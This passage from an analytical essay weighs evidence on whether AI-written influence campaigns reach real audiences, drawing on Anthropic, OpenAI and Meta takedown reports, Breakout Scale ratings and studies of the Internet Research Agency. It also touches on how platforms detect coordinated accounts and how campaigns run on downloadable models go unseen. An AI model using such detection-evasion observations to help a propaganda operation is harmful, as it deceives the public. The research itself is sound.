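Agents are an advance on earlier AI botnets. The 1,140-account network mentioned at the start, which Yang and Menczer described in 2023 and called fox8, promoted cryptocurrency websites. Some of its accounts exposed it by posting ChatGPT's refusals to write what the operator wanted. Fox8 is useful as history, but we can learn little from it about what agents could do in late 2026.

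### What the AI companies saw

AI companies often notice a campaign while its operators are still preparing it. Anthropic describes nine campaigns that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and rates eight on the Breakout Scale: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content got little or no authentic engagement.

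The French agency's sites, for example, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few drew any visible response from real readers. In Kenya, one person had Claude write batches of 50 tweets, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic concluded that the tweets reached only the fake accounts and local influencers involved.

The case most relevant to anger comes from Bangladesh. One person in a rural district used custom software to have Claude invent news in favour of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and against its opponents. The operator wanted the stories to be "hot and aggressive", and simple enough for villagers to understand. The software produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 longer stories, meant for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

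This is close to the scenario in the original inference, since one person with AI software produced a stream of angry posts at little cost. But the intended viewers were rural supporters of the party. Even if the stories infuriated them, that wouldn't show that anger had spread the stories beyond the party's base. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence of a wider audience, and it gives no view counts.

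Anthropic nevertheless rates the operation as Category Three because the videos appeared on several channels across several platforms. Nimmo's definition of Category Three requires breakout on more than one platform. The rating is right if independent channels picked up the videos, but Category Two would fit better if the channels belonged to the operator, and Anthropic doesn't establish who ran them. Anthropic also places a campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates in Category Three for being active on several platforms. Its ratings may therefore overstate how far some campaigns spread.

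In the only Category Four campaign, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station founded and funded by the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Local news outlets also carried the material. In another case, staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to prepare articles and broadcast text. One Telegram post matching this text had about 2,000 views, and other text went out on air.

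Anthropic found the widest real audiences in cases like these, where state media distributed the content. The audience came from the broadcaster, which would have had about as many listeners if people had written all the content. AI saved labour in these campaigns, but there is no sign that it increased their reach.

OpenAI reported similar results in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, using posts on X that linked to genuine news stories. The other criticized US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout from the first and put the second in Category One.

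The campaign about electricity bills raised a grievance similar to Mira's complaint about bus fares. Many Americans were already worried about the cost of electricity, so the operators didn't need to invent anything, but the posts hardly spread. A popular grievance doesn't help much if the accounts raising it have no audience. OpenAI didn't measure how angry the posts were, so the campaign's failure isn't evidence that anger doesn't help posts spread.

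The most useful comparison comes from a Russian network called Rybar. Its operators used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some of these comments got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the main reason for the difference was how popular the posting accounts were.

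Comparing posts from one batch removes many of the differences between campaigns, such as topic, operator and AI model. It isn't an experiment, and the operators may have given their best posts to their most popular accounts. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by wording alone. It suggests that a campaign with one popular account may reach more people than one with hundreds of unknown accounts posting similar text.

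### The Internet Research Agency's reach

In the best-known human-run campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency published posts that as many as 126 million American Facebook users could have seen between January 2015 and August 2017. By comparison, the twelve networks in Meta's 2026 report had fewer than 800,000 followers in total.

These figures measure different things, though. The 126 million includes anyone whose feed might have contained a single post in more than two and a half years, while someone who follows an account may see its posts every day. Nimmo points out that the Facebook figure also leaves out the agency's activity on Twitter, Instagram and YouTube.

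Exposure to the agency's posts was very uneven. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked a survey of nearly 1,500 Americans to the Twitter accounts they followed in 2016. The most exposed 1% of users received 70% of the exposures, and the top 10% received 98%. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent was exposed to about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from US politicians.

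With such a skewed distribution, few people's exposure is close to the average. Suppose 100 people are exposed to 400 posts in a day. If one person gets 280 of them and nine others share 112, the remaining 90 people get 8 posts between them. The average is four posts per person, but at least 82 people saw none.

The agency still ranked higher on the Breakout Scale than any of the rated AI cases. The Los Angeles Times embedded tweets from two of the agency's accounts in an article about Starbucks and refugees, apparently taking them for real Americans. Nimmo says breakouts from the agency's late-2016 operation led to policy effects. But by October 2019 the agency was operating on one platform with limited breakout.

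That decline is a reason for caution in comparing campaigns from different years. In 2016, platforms were barely looking for such operations, and the agency had years to build up its accounts. Most of the AI-assisted campaigns of 2026 faced teams whose job was to find them. If the older campaign reached more people, this may be because it ran longer and met less resistance, rather than because humans wrote its posts.

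Even the agency sometimes failed to get the people it reached to act. In May 2016, it secretly organized two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to protest against the centre, and about 60 came to oppose them. Nimmo notes that we can't call this a success or a failure without knowing what the agency wanted.

### AI and human content side by side

A better comparison uses AI and human content from the same platform and period. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) did this in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, using 91,452 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes. The AI-generated posts were significantly more likely to go viral, although they tended to come from smaller accounts.

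This is the strongest field evidence that AI content can spread further than human content, but it doesn't support the argument about anger, because the AI-generated posts were more positive in tone than the others and more often meant to entertain. They were also slightly less believable. A funny fake video of a politician may spread because people enjoy it, whether or not they believe it.

The way posts entered the dataset may also exaggerate the difference. If users write notes mainly on posts with at least 50,000 views, a celebrity's post can qualify with ordinary sharing, but a post from a small account has to spread much further than usual. Since AI-generated posts came more often from small accounts, the ones in the dataset would look unusually viral even if AI-generated posts in general spread no better than others. Ordinary people also posted many of the AI-generated posts, so the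 result isn't about automated accounts.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, before and after it began using AI to produce its articles in September 2023. Afterwards, the site published more and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

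Because the outlet stayed the same, this is good evidence that AI let it produce more without a noticeable loss of quality, although other things, such as its budget, could have changed at the same time. More importantly for the question of reach, Wack and colleagues measured output and persuasiveness, not how many real people read the site.

### Campaigns missing from the record

All the campaigns described here were found by someone. Suppose there are ten campaigns, nine clumsy and one skilful, and investigators catch eight of the clumsy ones. Every known campaign would then be a failure, even if the skilful one had reached millions of people.

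Meta says its detection still works against AI-enabled operations. It found this year's networks through the accounts' behaviour, technical traces and links to one another, which are harder to disguise than the wording of posts. It also says it usually blocks ads from Doppelganger, a large Russian campaign, before anyone sees them. This is credible, since better writing doesn't hide accounts that act together, but Meta can count only what it caught, and it has an interest in showing that its defences work. It found the Burke Institute network only after OpenAI shared information about it.

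Anthropic also stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience. Their low reach is partly a result of this early removal, so it doesn't show what the operators would have achieved if left alone.

Other biases make the recorded campaigns' reach look larger than is typical. Users and journalists have more chances to notice a campaign that reaches many people. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so typical misuse may have achieved even less.

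The Chinese operation that OpenAI reported in February 2026 shows that a large campaign can stay hidden. It had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it ran AI models on its own computers. OpenAI learned of its scale because someone involved used ChatGPT to edit status reports, and might otherwise have known nothing about it. But with that many staff, the operation isn't an example of automation replacing people, and we can't infer its reach from its size.

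AI companies can't see campaigns that run entirely on downloadable models, so platforms have to find them from the accounts alone. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, says in Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* that AI-generated text is harder to identify than AI-generated images and video. She adds that AI agents let fake accounts hold conversations, whereas older fake accounts often posted spam. Any malicious swarms of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe would be especially likely to be missing from the record.

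This is a serious worry, but an undetected campaign hasn't necessarily succeeded. If a campaign brought an angry story to tens of millions of people, journalists and researchers would probably notice the story, even if they mistakenly attributed it to ordinary users. A campaign can more easily go completely unnoticed if it is small, or if it adds a little to anger that is already widespread. In the second case, even its operators might not know how much of the spread they had caused.

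In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) writes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The record supports the first claim well. It also suggests that reach has depended more on having an existing audience, such as a popular account's followers or a broadcaster's listeners, than on who or what wrote the posts.

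None of the cases isolates the effect of anger or weak ties. To do that, researchers would need angry and calm versions of the same message from similar accounts, plus data on who saw each version and how closely the people who shared it were connected. Platforms hold much of this data for the campaigns they remove, but their public reports mostly give account totals, follower counts and a few sample posts.
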